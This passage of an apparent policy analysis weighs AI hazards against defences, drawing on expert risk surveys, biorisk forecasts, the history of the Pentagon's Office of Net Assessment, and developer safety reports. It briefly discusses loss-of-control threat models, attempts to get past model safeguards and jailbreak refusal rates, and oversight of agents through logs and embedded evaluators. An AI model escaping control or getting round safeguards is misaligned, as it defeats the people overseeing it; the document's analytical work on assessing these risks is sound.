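| Agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Wider access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

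"High impact" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in losses. The experts thought unreliable agents were the most likely to cause harm and loss of control the least likely. But 54% of them expected loss of control to be catastrophic if it happened, with more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses.

The panel's top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that the panel put the chance of harm from this threat at 40–50%, with 201 to 1,000 deaths a year. The panel put the chance of harm from loss of control at 10–20%, with deaths in the top band, which has no upper limit. Multiplying chance by deaths gives roughly 80 to 500 expected deaths a year for dangerous capabilities and at least 100 for loss of control, so the scores can't show which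 threat is worse.

The article also describes loss of control as comparable in likelihood and consequence to a pandemic in the British assessment. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Britain's influenza scenario had hundreds of times more deaths than the top consequence band requires, so a risk could fall in the same band with far fewer deaths.

### What "inadequate" measures

An expert who calls a measure inadequate is judging both how much harm it stops and how much remaining harm is acceptable. Suppose two experts agree that current measures would stop 90% of the harm from loss of control. If only one of them finds the remaining 10% acceptable, they will give opposite answers about the same defence. Two others might both answer "inadequate" even though one thinks the measures stop 10% of the harm and the other thinks 90%. The 93% is therefore a share of opinions, and we can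 infer little from it about how much harm the defences stop.

The question also covered only government action. Developers' safeguards and hospitals' backups are defences too, and an expert could rate both highly while calling the law inadequate.

Some of the reasoning behind the ratings is easier to check. The organisers point out that Australia has one regulator for AI in medical devices and another for AI in aviation, but none responsible for general-purpose AI. Anyone can verify this by reading the law. The gap shows that a defence is missing, but not how much harm that defence would prevent.

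Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release for the survey, describes the experts as coming from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but doesn't explain how the organisers chose them. Good Ancestors, which helps to run the Australians for AI Safety campaign, wants an Australian AI Act. People who agree to take part in such a group's survey may be more worried than their colleagues, which would raise all the percentages in the table.

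According to the press release, the experts' estimates of catastrophic death tolls apply "unless Government puts effective regulation in place". But the release gives no estimate of the toll with that regulation, so the survey can't show how many lives the proposed law would save.

### Twenty-four risks in two scenarios

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, did ask for estimates with and without extra defences. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

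The study asked experts about 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

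| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts estimated that under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%. Environmental harm was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with mitigations its 12% chance of catastrophe was as high as any. The experts apparently thought that pragmatic mitigations could do more about a race between developers than about AI's use of energy and resources.

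The first column already shows residual risk, because existing practices include existing defences. Two other accounts of the study obscure this. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a press statement, says the business-as-usual figures apply if "no action is taken to reduce risk". *Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion paper, compares the ratings with the risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge. Its main text describes the ratings as the harm to expect if companies adopt no AI-specific mitigations, although a footnote gives the full definition. A reader of either could mistake the 21.5% for gross risk and subtract today's defences a second time.

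The mitigations are vague. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have steered the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have pictured better chatbot filters and another an international treaty. They also didn't ask which measures would work, so an official can't use the fall from 21.5% to 12% to choose between measures.

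"Catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. Treating $100 billion in damage as equal to a million deaths values a life at $100,000, far less than rich countries usually assume when they set safety rules. The financial threshold is therefore much easier to reach, and much of the 21.5% may be the chance of very expensive damage. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on one kind of harm.

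#### Vulnerable sectors

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, based on exposure (how much a sector depends on AI or deals with it) and sensitivity (how badly it would suffer if the harm occurred). They rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable. Health care scored 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI, while hotels and farms scored lower because they use less AI.

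Saeri and colleagues reported these vulnerability ratings separately from severity, so the ratings did not change the severity ranking. That was sensible, because an expert who estimates the harm from cyberattacks has presumably already considered which sectors they would hit, and multiplying severity by vulnerability would count those sectors twice.

The sector ratings can help a government decide where to look for weak defences, but they don't measure the defences. Two banks may depend equally on AI even though only one has ever restored its records from a backup. The definition has no separate category for that difference, which Gandhi and colleagues would class as coping capacity.

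### An epidemic with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked a narrower question that named specific defences. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

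The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also gives the experts' median answers for two other scenarios. In the first, AI lets half of all non-experts make live influenza virus. In the second, AI does the same, but two sets of safeguards are in place. Developers of frontier models keep the weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies require suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen both customers and orders. The minimum expected deaths can be calculated from these medians.

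| Condition | Chance in the year | Expected deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The safeguards remove 0.85 of the 1.25 percentage points, which is 68% of the total risk and 89% of the 0.95 points that AI adds. An assessor should state which total the percentage refers to, because a minister who hears "89%" may think that hardly any risk is left, when the remaining 0.4% is still higher than the baseline.

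Conditional questions of this kind come closest to a net assessment. The same people estimate the same event in the same year, first with a stronger attack and then with a stronger defence, so one answer can be subtracted from the other. The Australian survey doesn't allow this because it rated harm and adequacy on separate scales. The Delphi study does, but it leaves the defences undefined. The conditional questions attribute the difference of at least 850 expected deaths a year to specific measures, so a government can compare it with their cost.

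Subtracting one figure from another still needs care, because each is the median answer to its own question and the gap need not be any one expert's estimate of what the safeguards achieve. A condition can also imply other changes. If all major economies have made screening compulsory, they may have done so after a frightening near miss, and may have stockpiled more vaccines as well. An expert who imagines that scenario will credit screening with some of the vaccines' effect. Asking experts to hold everything else fixed reduces the problem, though they may find it hard to do.

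The conditions assumed in the 0.4% estimate are also some way off. Open-weight models match frontier models within months, and the American and British screening rules described earlier leave out many suppliers. The figure is better read as an estimate of what these defences might achieve than of today's risk.

### How the forecasts compared with events

The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5% under another of the study's conditions, that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that worked with the institute on the comparison. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

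Taken literally, the forecast then implies an annual risk of about 1.5%. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The first panel may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would be more useful in a real laboratory than o3 was. The two panels may also have had different views.

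The later panel also predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices before anyone had seen them. The table compares the median predictions for completing the core tasks with the results.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Whole panel's prediction | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
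| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, which is true of the success rates but not of uplift. Even for the success rates, the differences between groups could be due to chance, because there were so few forecasters. The virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third. That is closer to the result than the superforecasters' doubling, and close to the 1.4-fold uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated from all five tasks.

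Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a written test, and they overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work. An assessor who knows only about the first error might raise every risk estimate on the grounds that experts underrate AI, but the second error suggests that they overrate it. Neither error is enough to determine how useful the models of late 2026 would be to a novice.

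When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the estimate includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained biologists, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about either.

They also gave estimates for hypothetical future trials. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world where half of non-experts could make influenza. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but success at the trial's tasks is only part of making influenza, and the two panels may have reached similar numbers by making the same assumptions.

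### What averaging and track records can correct

Forecasters in the later survey disagreed widely around the median. A quarter put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference across the middle half of the panel. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. They may have been partly learning and partly following the group, but the survey data are not enough to separate the two effects.

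When opinions are this far apart, the mean and the median can differ widely. If five experts answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 4.3%. Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which may explain part of the gap between a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks and a 0.3% chance of an epidemic. The 21% figure also covers five years and many more kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but those estimates are for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people.

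Averaging reduces errors that differ from one expert to the next, but not errors they share. Suppose a risk is really 10%, each of 100 experts is typically off by 8 points in either direction, and all of them make an assumption that adds 6 points. In the average, the individual errors shrink to about 0.8 points but the shared 6 points remain, so the estimate is near 16%. Adding a thousand experts who make the same assumption would not bring it closer to 10%. Similarly, the Delphi study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, from 17% to 26%, reflects how much the average might vary with a different draw of similar experts, but not any error they share.

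The panels may share errors. The Delphi team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form, which may attract those who worry most. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields. The panels are not fully separate, since Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, had contributed to the Australian one.

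A forecaster's track record could in principle reveal such errors, but rare events provide few outcomes to check forecasts against. If the true chance of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, the probability of ten years without one is 97%. If the chance is 1.5% a year, the probability is still 86%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore barely help anyone decide between the two estimates.

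Researchers can instead score forecasters on related questions with early answers, as Parry and colleagues did. The 15 people who best predicted the trial's results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before seeing them and 0.10% afterwards, both lower than the panel as a whole. This is a reason to lean towards the lower figures, but only slightly, because 15 people is a small group, the cut-off was arbitrary, and skill at predicting an eight-week trial may not carry over to predicting an epidemic.

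The same approach would work for defences. A panel could forecast what share of gene-synthesis orders suppliers will screen next year, or how many AI-designed sequences the screening software will miss in its next test. Researchers could check these forecasts within months and learn whether the panel tends to overrate defences, which neither the trial nor the virology test can reveal. On the attack side, the later panel has already made testable forecasts. It expects 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeats the trial with models from 2026, and 11% with models from 2030.

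## Who can see both the hazard and the defence

A panel of forecasters can pool what its members know, but it can't supply facts that none of them has seen. An AI developer is usually the first to know what its newest model can do. A hospital's technicians know which machines they haven't repaired, and an intelligence agency may know who is looking for a weapon. An assessor comparing the hazard with the defence needs information from all of them, and each has reasons not to share it. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment dealt with a version of this problem for more than 50 years.

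### An office with a direct line to the top

Marshall made his first attempt in August 1972, when he ran a small group on the staff of the National Security Council. He proposed comparing how well the American and Soviet military establishments worked. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, objected to doing this jointly with other departments and to starting without a well-understood method. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, then postponed it until after the election. By March 1973 nothing had begun, according to the papers released with Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973).

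Marshall set out five options for Kissinger. He warned that ordering the studies would "almost certainly cause a confrontation with Defense". If his own few staff did the work, they would spend much of their time "badgering" the CIA for data, and agencies that had not taken part could dispute the conclusions. He recommended agreeing on one small study with Laird's successor, Elliot Richardson. Three weeks later Kissinger ordered the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA to form a committee under Marshall to define the method. Marshall had told him that such a committee was unlikely to produce much of value, though it might get the main departments involved.

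Kissinger and the next defence secretary, James Schlesinger, then agreed to set up an office inside the Pentagon, and Marshall became its director in November 1973. The department had resisted the comparison, but the people making it now worked there, which presumably gave them easier access to data on American forces.

The office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that other officials could not block or weaken them, according to CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025). It didn't command troops or run weapons programmes, so Marshall could tell the Navy in 1974 that its charts were misleading without criticising his own work. He described the office's job as "to inform, not to please". He stayed for more than 41 years, until January 2015, and the office typically looked 20 to 30 years ahead.

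This history suggests five conditions for a useful net assessment. The assessors need data on both sides, direct access to someone who can act, independence from the people who run the defences, and enough time to follow a trend. They also need to keep their diagnosis separate from any campaign for a remedy. A single office's experience can't show that all five are necessary, but the early papers show how the work stops when data or cooperation is missing.

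### Complaints about contracts and missing assessments

The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million a year. If twelve people supervised all of that research, each was responsible for about $1.7 million a year, which may help explain why the paperwork was poor.

Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, began examining the contracts in 2019, starting with those of Stefan Halper, a professor who had also been an FBI informant. In January 2020 he asked for a list of five years of contracts, with their titles and costs. The office classified the entire list it sent, and its director, James Baker, refused to change the classification. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Grassley (2025) called that position "indefensible" and said the office had lost its way. He objected to a workshop paper on whether Americans are a warlike people and to a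 study of how Vladimir Putin's movements might relate to his brain and his decisions. The complaint about the Putin study is weaker, because analysts have good reason to study an opponent's leader, even if this was a doubtful way to do it.

Adam Lovinger, an analyst at the office, also complained about its contractors' studies. Fox News quotes a 2016 email in which he told Baker that he had heard people call them "derivative" and "college-level". He said that one contractor had copied text from a World Bank report.

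Auditors later confirmed some of the failings. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) found that staff had not followed federal and departmental rules. Senator Grassley summarised the details in the Congressional Record (2022). On 20 contracts, staff had wrongly carried out duties that belonged to a contracting officer's representative, and the contract files were incomplete, with some signed contracts missing.

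The most serious complaint about the office, for anyone who wants to copy it, is that it stopped producing its main product. Grassley told the Senate in July 2020 that, according to a deposition by Baker, the office had performed no annual net assessments since 2007 (Congressional Record, 2020). He also said that the Pentagon had removed the word "shall" that April from a directive about producing them (The Washington Times, 2020). He proposed halving the office's budget to $10 million and requiring an assessment every year.

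Krepinevich, who once worked in the office and wrote the essay CNAS published, replies that the office repeatedly gave leaders important and often contrarian analysis. His main example is China, which the office studied as a future rival in the 1990s, when few people in Washington did. This defends the office's ideas well but doesn't answer the complaint about annual assessments. An office can have a valuable insight every few years without repeating the same measurement each year, and only repeated measurement would show whether the balance was getting better or worse.

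The direct line may have made this lapse easier to miss. It kept other officials from diluting the findings, but it also left fewer readers to notice that a yearly document had stopped arriving. A sixth condition is therefore that someone outside the office must be able to check what it produces.

### Closure and an uncertain return

On 13 March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's "disestablishment". He had its civilian staff reassigned and its contracts ended, and gave his deputy 30 days to plan how to rebuild it to suit Hegseth's priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would rebuild it "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities", Bertuca (2025) reports in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*.

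Parnell gave efficiency and accountability as the reasons for the closure. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that the motive was at least partly political. It cites a Pentagon social media post from the next day that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Grassley's criticisms, which he had repeated five weeks earlier, also gave Hegseth an administrative reason, and the public evidence doesn't show which reason mattered more.

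Accounts of what happened next seem to conflict. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, and its budget is reportedly smaller than before. But the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials*, current to June 2026, lists Net Assessment among former and disestablished positions. The entry for its director ends on 13 March 2025 and includes no revival.

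Both can be true, because the list covers senior posts and its compilers say it is not comprehensive. Most likely, a smaller office now works at a lower level. The old director was a principal staff assistant, a rank that gave him direct access to the secretary, and nobody on the June 2026 list holds that post. If this reading is right, the Pentagon still has people who do net assessment, but they no longer have the direct access that made the original office unusual.

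A single powerful reader can protect an office from the rest of the bureaucracy, but can also close it with a memo. Creating an assessor by law gives only partial protection. Congress set up the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 1983 to provide independent oversight. The Trump administration has since cut its authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30 and the programmes it oversees from 251 to 152, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, relaying a report in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. Each staff member would cover about five programmes instead of two. An assessor of AI would need a protected budget as well as a legal mandate, and preferably more than one reader with the power to object if the reports stopped.

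### Where the knowledge about AI sits

During the Cold War, the American government owned the Blue forces and ran the agencies that watched Red. With AI, private companies hold much of the information about both the hazard and the defence.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | What its models can do with safeguards off; its users' requests; its agents' logs | Rivals' unreleased models; weaknesses in other organisations' networks |
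| Hospital, water company or other infrastructure owner | Its own weak points, repair times and drills | What the next model will be able to do |
| Intelligence agency or police force | Some groups' plans and methods | Developers' internal tests, unless the developers share them |
| Supplier of synthetic DNA | Its own orders and customers | What the same customer ordered elsewhere |

The breach of Hugging Face shows why this division is a problem. OpenAI had its agents' logs and Hugging Face had signs of an intrusion, but nobody connected the two for nine days.

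Information can also arrive too late to be useful. The hospitals in the earlier example needed nine months to patch their systems but had a window of five, which left them exposed for four months. If the developer had noticed the dangerous ability while training the model and warned them four months sooner, the hospitals would have finished just in time. Neither side could have worked this out alone, because the developer doesn't know how long patching takes and the hospitals don't know that they need to start.

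Also, no single person can act on the whole comparison, as the defence secretary can. A company's executives decide whether to release a model, hospital managers decide when to install fixes, and a legislature decides whether DNA suppliers must screen their orders. An assessment sent only to the head of government would miss most of these people, but if it went to all of them, each might wait for the others to act. The assessor should therefore at least state which gap each reader can close.

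Independent assessment is hardest to arrange for defences. The officials who know most about a country's pandemic plans are usually the ones who wrote them, and Britain's risk assessments cited a SARS plan for years without anyone checking that it existed. One way round this is to use tests whose results the tester can't choose. For example, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range, but then had to report that two had.

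A horizon of 20 to 30 years is of little use for a technology whose leading models can change within months. The useful lesson from Marshall's long tenure is continuity. A team that stays in place while ministers and company executives come and go can run the same test on each new model, repeat the same drill at the same hospitals, and remember why an earlier estimate was wrong.

### Joining threat evaluation to countermeasures

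*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments give one institution, or a small group of institutions, the lead in evaluating the gravest AI threats. Philip Zelikow, a historian, directed the staff of the US commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks. His co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Jason Matheny, who then ran RAND.

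They want the institution to examine what the most dangerous people and governments could do with the most advanced models, including models quite unlike any that private companies in democracies are building. They also want it to examine the threat of losing control of a highly capable model. The institution's findings would guide work on countermeasures (tools that stop or weaken an attack) and preparedness (society's ability to cope).

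They join these tasks because the people who study a threat are usually best at working out what would stop it. Vaccine designers, for example, have to work with dangerous pathogens, often in expensive high-security laboratories. Countermeasures to AI will probably use advanced AI too, so the institution would need help from its developers. It might also need data that only governments hold, such as classified intelligence, police records and signals from government networks. The institution would therefore act as an intermediary, working inside and outside the companies while protecting their trade secrets.

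This would give better access to both sides than any arrangement in which each party studies only its own part. It would also do work that developers can't do for themselves. Zelikow and colleagues pointed out in December 2024 that the best open-weight model might already be Chinese, and an evaluator limited to American companies' products would miss such a model. They add that the pioneers of a technology are often the people most surprised by how others use it, so a developer may know its model in detail and still not foresee how it will be misused.

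However, joining the tasks weakens independence, because an institution that designs a countermeasure then judges its own work. The study of DNA screening is a mild example. The researchers who reported that updated software caught 97% of the most likely variants had helped to write the updates. Their figure may be right, but a separate group should test it. One institution could still house both tasks if the people who attack a countermeasure report to someone other than the people who built it.

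Zelikow and colleagues want evaluators to set a product's risks beside its benefits but leave democratic government to decide whether the benefits are worth the risks. This separation is hard to maintain in practice. They expect that if a public institute found that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its usefulness, the finding could expose the maker to lawsuits large enough to bankrupt it. Evaluators who know this may soften their wording, and companies have a strong incentive to press them to do so. Publishing the test results separately from the judgement about benefits would make such pressure easier to detect.

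Of the three tasks, the proposal covers preparedness in the least detail. According to the proposal, the United States is poorly prepared for biological dangers and AI will make less skilled hackers more productive, but the passage on preparedness offers no way to measure either problem. A government that adopted the plan as written might understand the threat very well but know little about how many hospitals could restore their records.

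Zelikow and colleagues also want governments to have options ready in case AI systems begin to speed up their own development substantially. This requires continuous access to the most advanced models, because officials must judge when to take extraordinary measures to secure them. The argument is strongest for loss of control, because access that begins at a model's release may come too late.

### Developers' safety reports as partial net assessments

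At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish how they assess the risks of their models. They also promised not to release models above thresholds they themselves considered "intolerable". A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards.

Under a threshold rule, the developer first tests the model with its safeguards off to see whether it has the dangerous ability. If it does, the developer tries to get past the safeguards, and releases the model only if it judges that they hold well enough. The ability corresponds to gross risk, and the strength of the safeguards to the share of that risk they stop, so a safety report that covers both is a net assessment of one model against one layer of defence. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests under attack is evidence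 about the safeguards.

Two things outside the company can change the answer: the models that attackers could use instead, and the defences of the people they attack. Suppose a new model would let criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year if it had no safeguards, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. The blocked criminals can switch to an open-weight model, with which they succeed half as often.

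| Developer's choice | Successes with the new model | Successes with the open-weight model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Release it with safeguards | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Release it without safeguards | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The developer could truthfully report that its safeguards stop 90% of attacks made with its model. For society as a whole, they stop only 45%, because half of the criminals turned away succeed with the other model. If hospitals and companies then improved their defences enough to stop 80% of the attacks that reached them, the number of successful attacks after a safeguarded release would fall from 55 to 11. The developer's tests would not measure either number.

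In the table, releasing one developer's model adds only five attacks to the 50 that would happen anyway, but judging a release by that increase is a poor rule if every developer follows it. The next developer would start from 55 and add five more, and so on, and each could show that its own contribution was small. Only someone who can see all the models can add up the total. A developer that ignores its rivals makes the opposite mistake, since it may withhold a model that would have helped defenders even though withholding it does little to hinder attackers.

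The result also changes over time. If no open-weight model has the ability yet, the safeguards stop 90 of the 100 attacks. Once a comparable open-weight model appears, they stop only 45, even though the safeguards themselves haven't changed. A safety report therefore needs to estimate when others will catch up, and somebody has to revise it when they do.

A developer has an interest in judging its own safeguards good enough, because it earns money from a release and loses ground to competitors by delaying. Zelikow and colleagues write that companies "should not grade their own homework", but they add that government agencies may lack the expertise or equipment to do all of the testing themselves. They compare this to the testing of new medicines and large aircraft, where regulators also rely on manufacturers for much of the work.

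### Institutes, embedded evaluators and auditors

Britain and the United States both set up public institutes to test AI models around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. At the end of 2024 the British institute belonged to the science department and the American one to the Department of Commerce. They had agreed to work together and begun testing models from three leading companies before release. An American presidential memorandum of October 2024 made the US institute a hub for evaluating national security threats, with authority to do classified work alongside the security agencies. Zelikow and colleagues thought Britain might be further ahead in such sensitive testing. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

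AISI, a public body, was able to examine the hazard closely by testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which an outsider can do with a closed model only if the developer cooperates. It has seen less of the defences, because none of the cyber ranges it reported on in 2026 had a security team responding to the attack.

An institute can have access to a model without having power over its release. It may have excellent access because a company trusts it, and lose that access after a damaging report. If its testing depends on voluntary agreements, as it did in 2024, the company can choose which version to hand over and how many days to allow. A legal right to test would remove that choice, but it might make companies less willing to explain what the testers are looking at. Marshall faced a similar trade-off in 1973, when he advised against an order that would have compelled the Pentagon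 to cooperate and preferred a smaller study with its consent.

Unlike a visiting tester, an evaluator embedded in a company with access to its internal systems could follow a model through training, read the logs of its agents, and notice when staff leave a worrying result out of the final report. This matters most for assessing loss of control. But embedded evaluators spend their days with the people they are evaluating, and may come to share their assumptions or hope to be hired by them. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this problem and let them see several developers' models. Their contracts should let them report a serious danger to a government without asking the company first.

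Outside auditors are more independent but see less. They typically arrive after the event and check a company's records against its stated policy. The January 2022 audit of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment found that the office had mishandled its contracts. But the audit's objective was to check compliance with contracting rules, and an office could follow those rules and still misjudge China. An auditor of an AI developer might likewise confirm that the company ran every test it had promised without learning whether the tests were any good.

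Auditors also have to check more than a few items to find a defence that exists only on paper. If a company lists 100 safeguards and five of them don't exist, an auditor who picks ten at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the missing five. To have a 95% chance, the auditor has to check 45. Each check is simple, because the auditor just asks to see the safeguard work, but checking that many takes time. The auditor also needs the right to choose the sample, because a company that picks the ten safeguards itself can pass every time by leaving out the missing ones.

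These arrangements work best together, because an embedded evaluator can tell an auditor where to look, and a public institute can run the same test on every company's models. But even combined, they would mostly cover the hazard and the developers' own safeguards. An evaluator inside each leading developer would still not know how quickly a water company installs repairs. Government is better placed to collect that information, because it already holds some of it and can require hospitals, utilities and DNA suppliers to report more. An institute that tests models would need the power to ask for those figures, or a partner with that power.

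### How much to keep secret

A full comparison of attack and defence would list the defence's weakest points. Criminals would find this very useful, so some of it has to stay secret. But secrecy can hide mistakes from the people who might correct them, as it did when RAND's analysts overestimated Soviet bombers in the 1950s.

The Pentagon recently withdrew 25 years of annual reports by its weapons-testing office from public view, arguing that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details to identify American weaknesses. Lebanon24 reports that authorised users can still read them on a secure network. Critics answer that the reports often embarrassed arms manufacturers and military officials who wanted to bring weapons into service quickly. They also say the Pentagon removed only the pages that led to the reports and that some direct links still work.

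The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because a model can read thousands of pages and connect a fault in one report with a delay in another, which would take a human analyst weeks. But the argument supports withholding new details more than withdrawing old reports, which any serious adversary could have copied years ago. Members of Congress can presumably still ask for the reports, but journalists, outside engineers and voters have lost the easiest way to find out whether a weapon works.

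Whether keeping a flaw secret makes people safer depends largely on how quickly someone fixes it. In the table's invented example, an assessor finds a serious flaw in a power company's network. If nobody outside the company knows about it, the company is under little pressure to fix it, but attackers are also less likely to discover it.

| What the assessor does | Time to repair | Chance of an attack each month | Chance of an attack before the repair |
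|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the flaw secret | 36 months | 2% | 52% |
| Publishes it at once | 3 months | 20% | 49% |
| Tells the company and a regulator, who sets a deadline | 6 months | 2% | 11% |

Full secrecy and immediate publication are almost equally bad. Telling a few people who can force a repair is much better, as long as the regulator enforces the deadline. AI changes the figures by helping attackers find flaws on their own. If their monthly chance of finding and using the secret flaw rises from 2% to 10%, the chance of an attack before the repair rises to 98% under full secrecy and 47% with a regulator's deadline. Confidential reporting then has hardly any advantage over publication unless the repair also becomes faster. So AI makes published details more dangerous, as the Pentagon argues, but it also makes secrecy less safe.

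Much of an assessment can be public without helping an attacker. An institute can report that a model captured a simulated network in 12 of 12 runs, and describe the conditions, without printing the commands the model used. A health ministry can publish the share of hospitals that restored their records within 48 hours in the latest drill without naming those that failed. Readers could follow the trend and question the method, and a smaller group with security clearance could see the names. The British government already splits its risk assessment this way, into a classified version and a public register.

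The Office of Net Assessment was wrong to classify its entire list of contracts. An adversary might have learned from some titles what the office was worried about, but hiding every title and cost also kept the public from seeing what the office was buying with $20 million a year. The Department of Defense Inspector General did better with its evaluation of the office in March 2022, classifying the report but releasing a redacted copy.

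Who decides what to withhold also matters. Baker ruled that the list of his own office's contracts should stay classified, even though a senator was using it to investigate that office. The head of an AI institute, or of a company's safety team, would have the same conflict of interest over a report of a failed test. An outside reviewer with clearance to read the whole document and authority to release parts of it could separate the details that would help an attacker from those that would only embarrass the people in charge.
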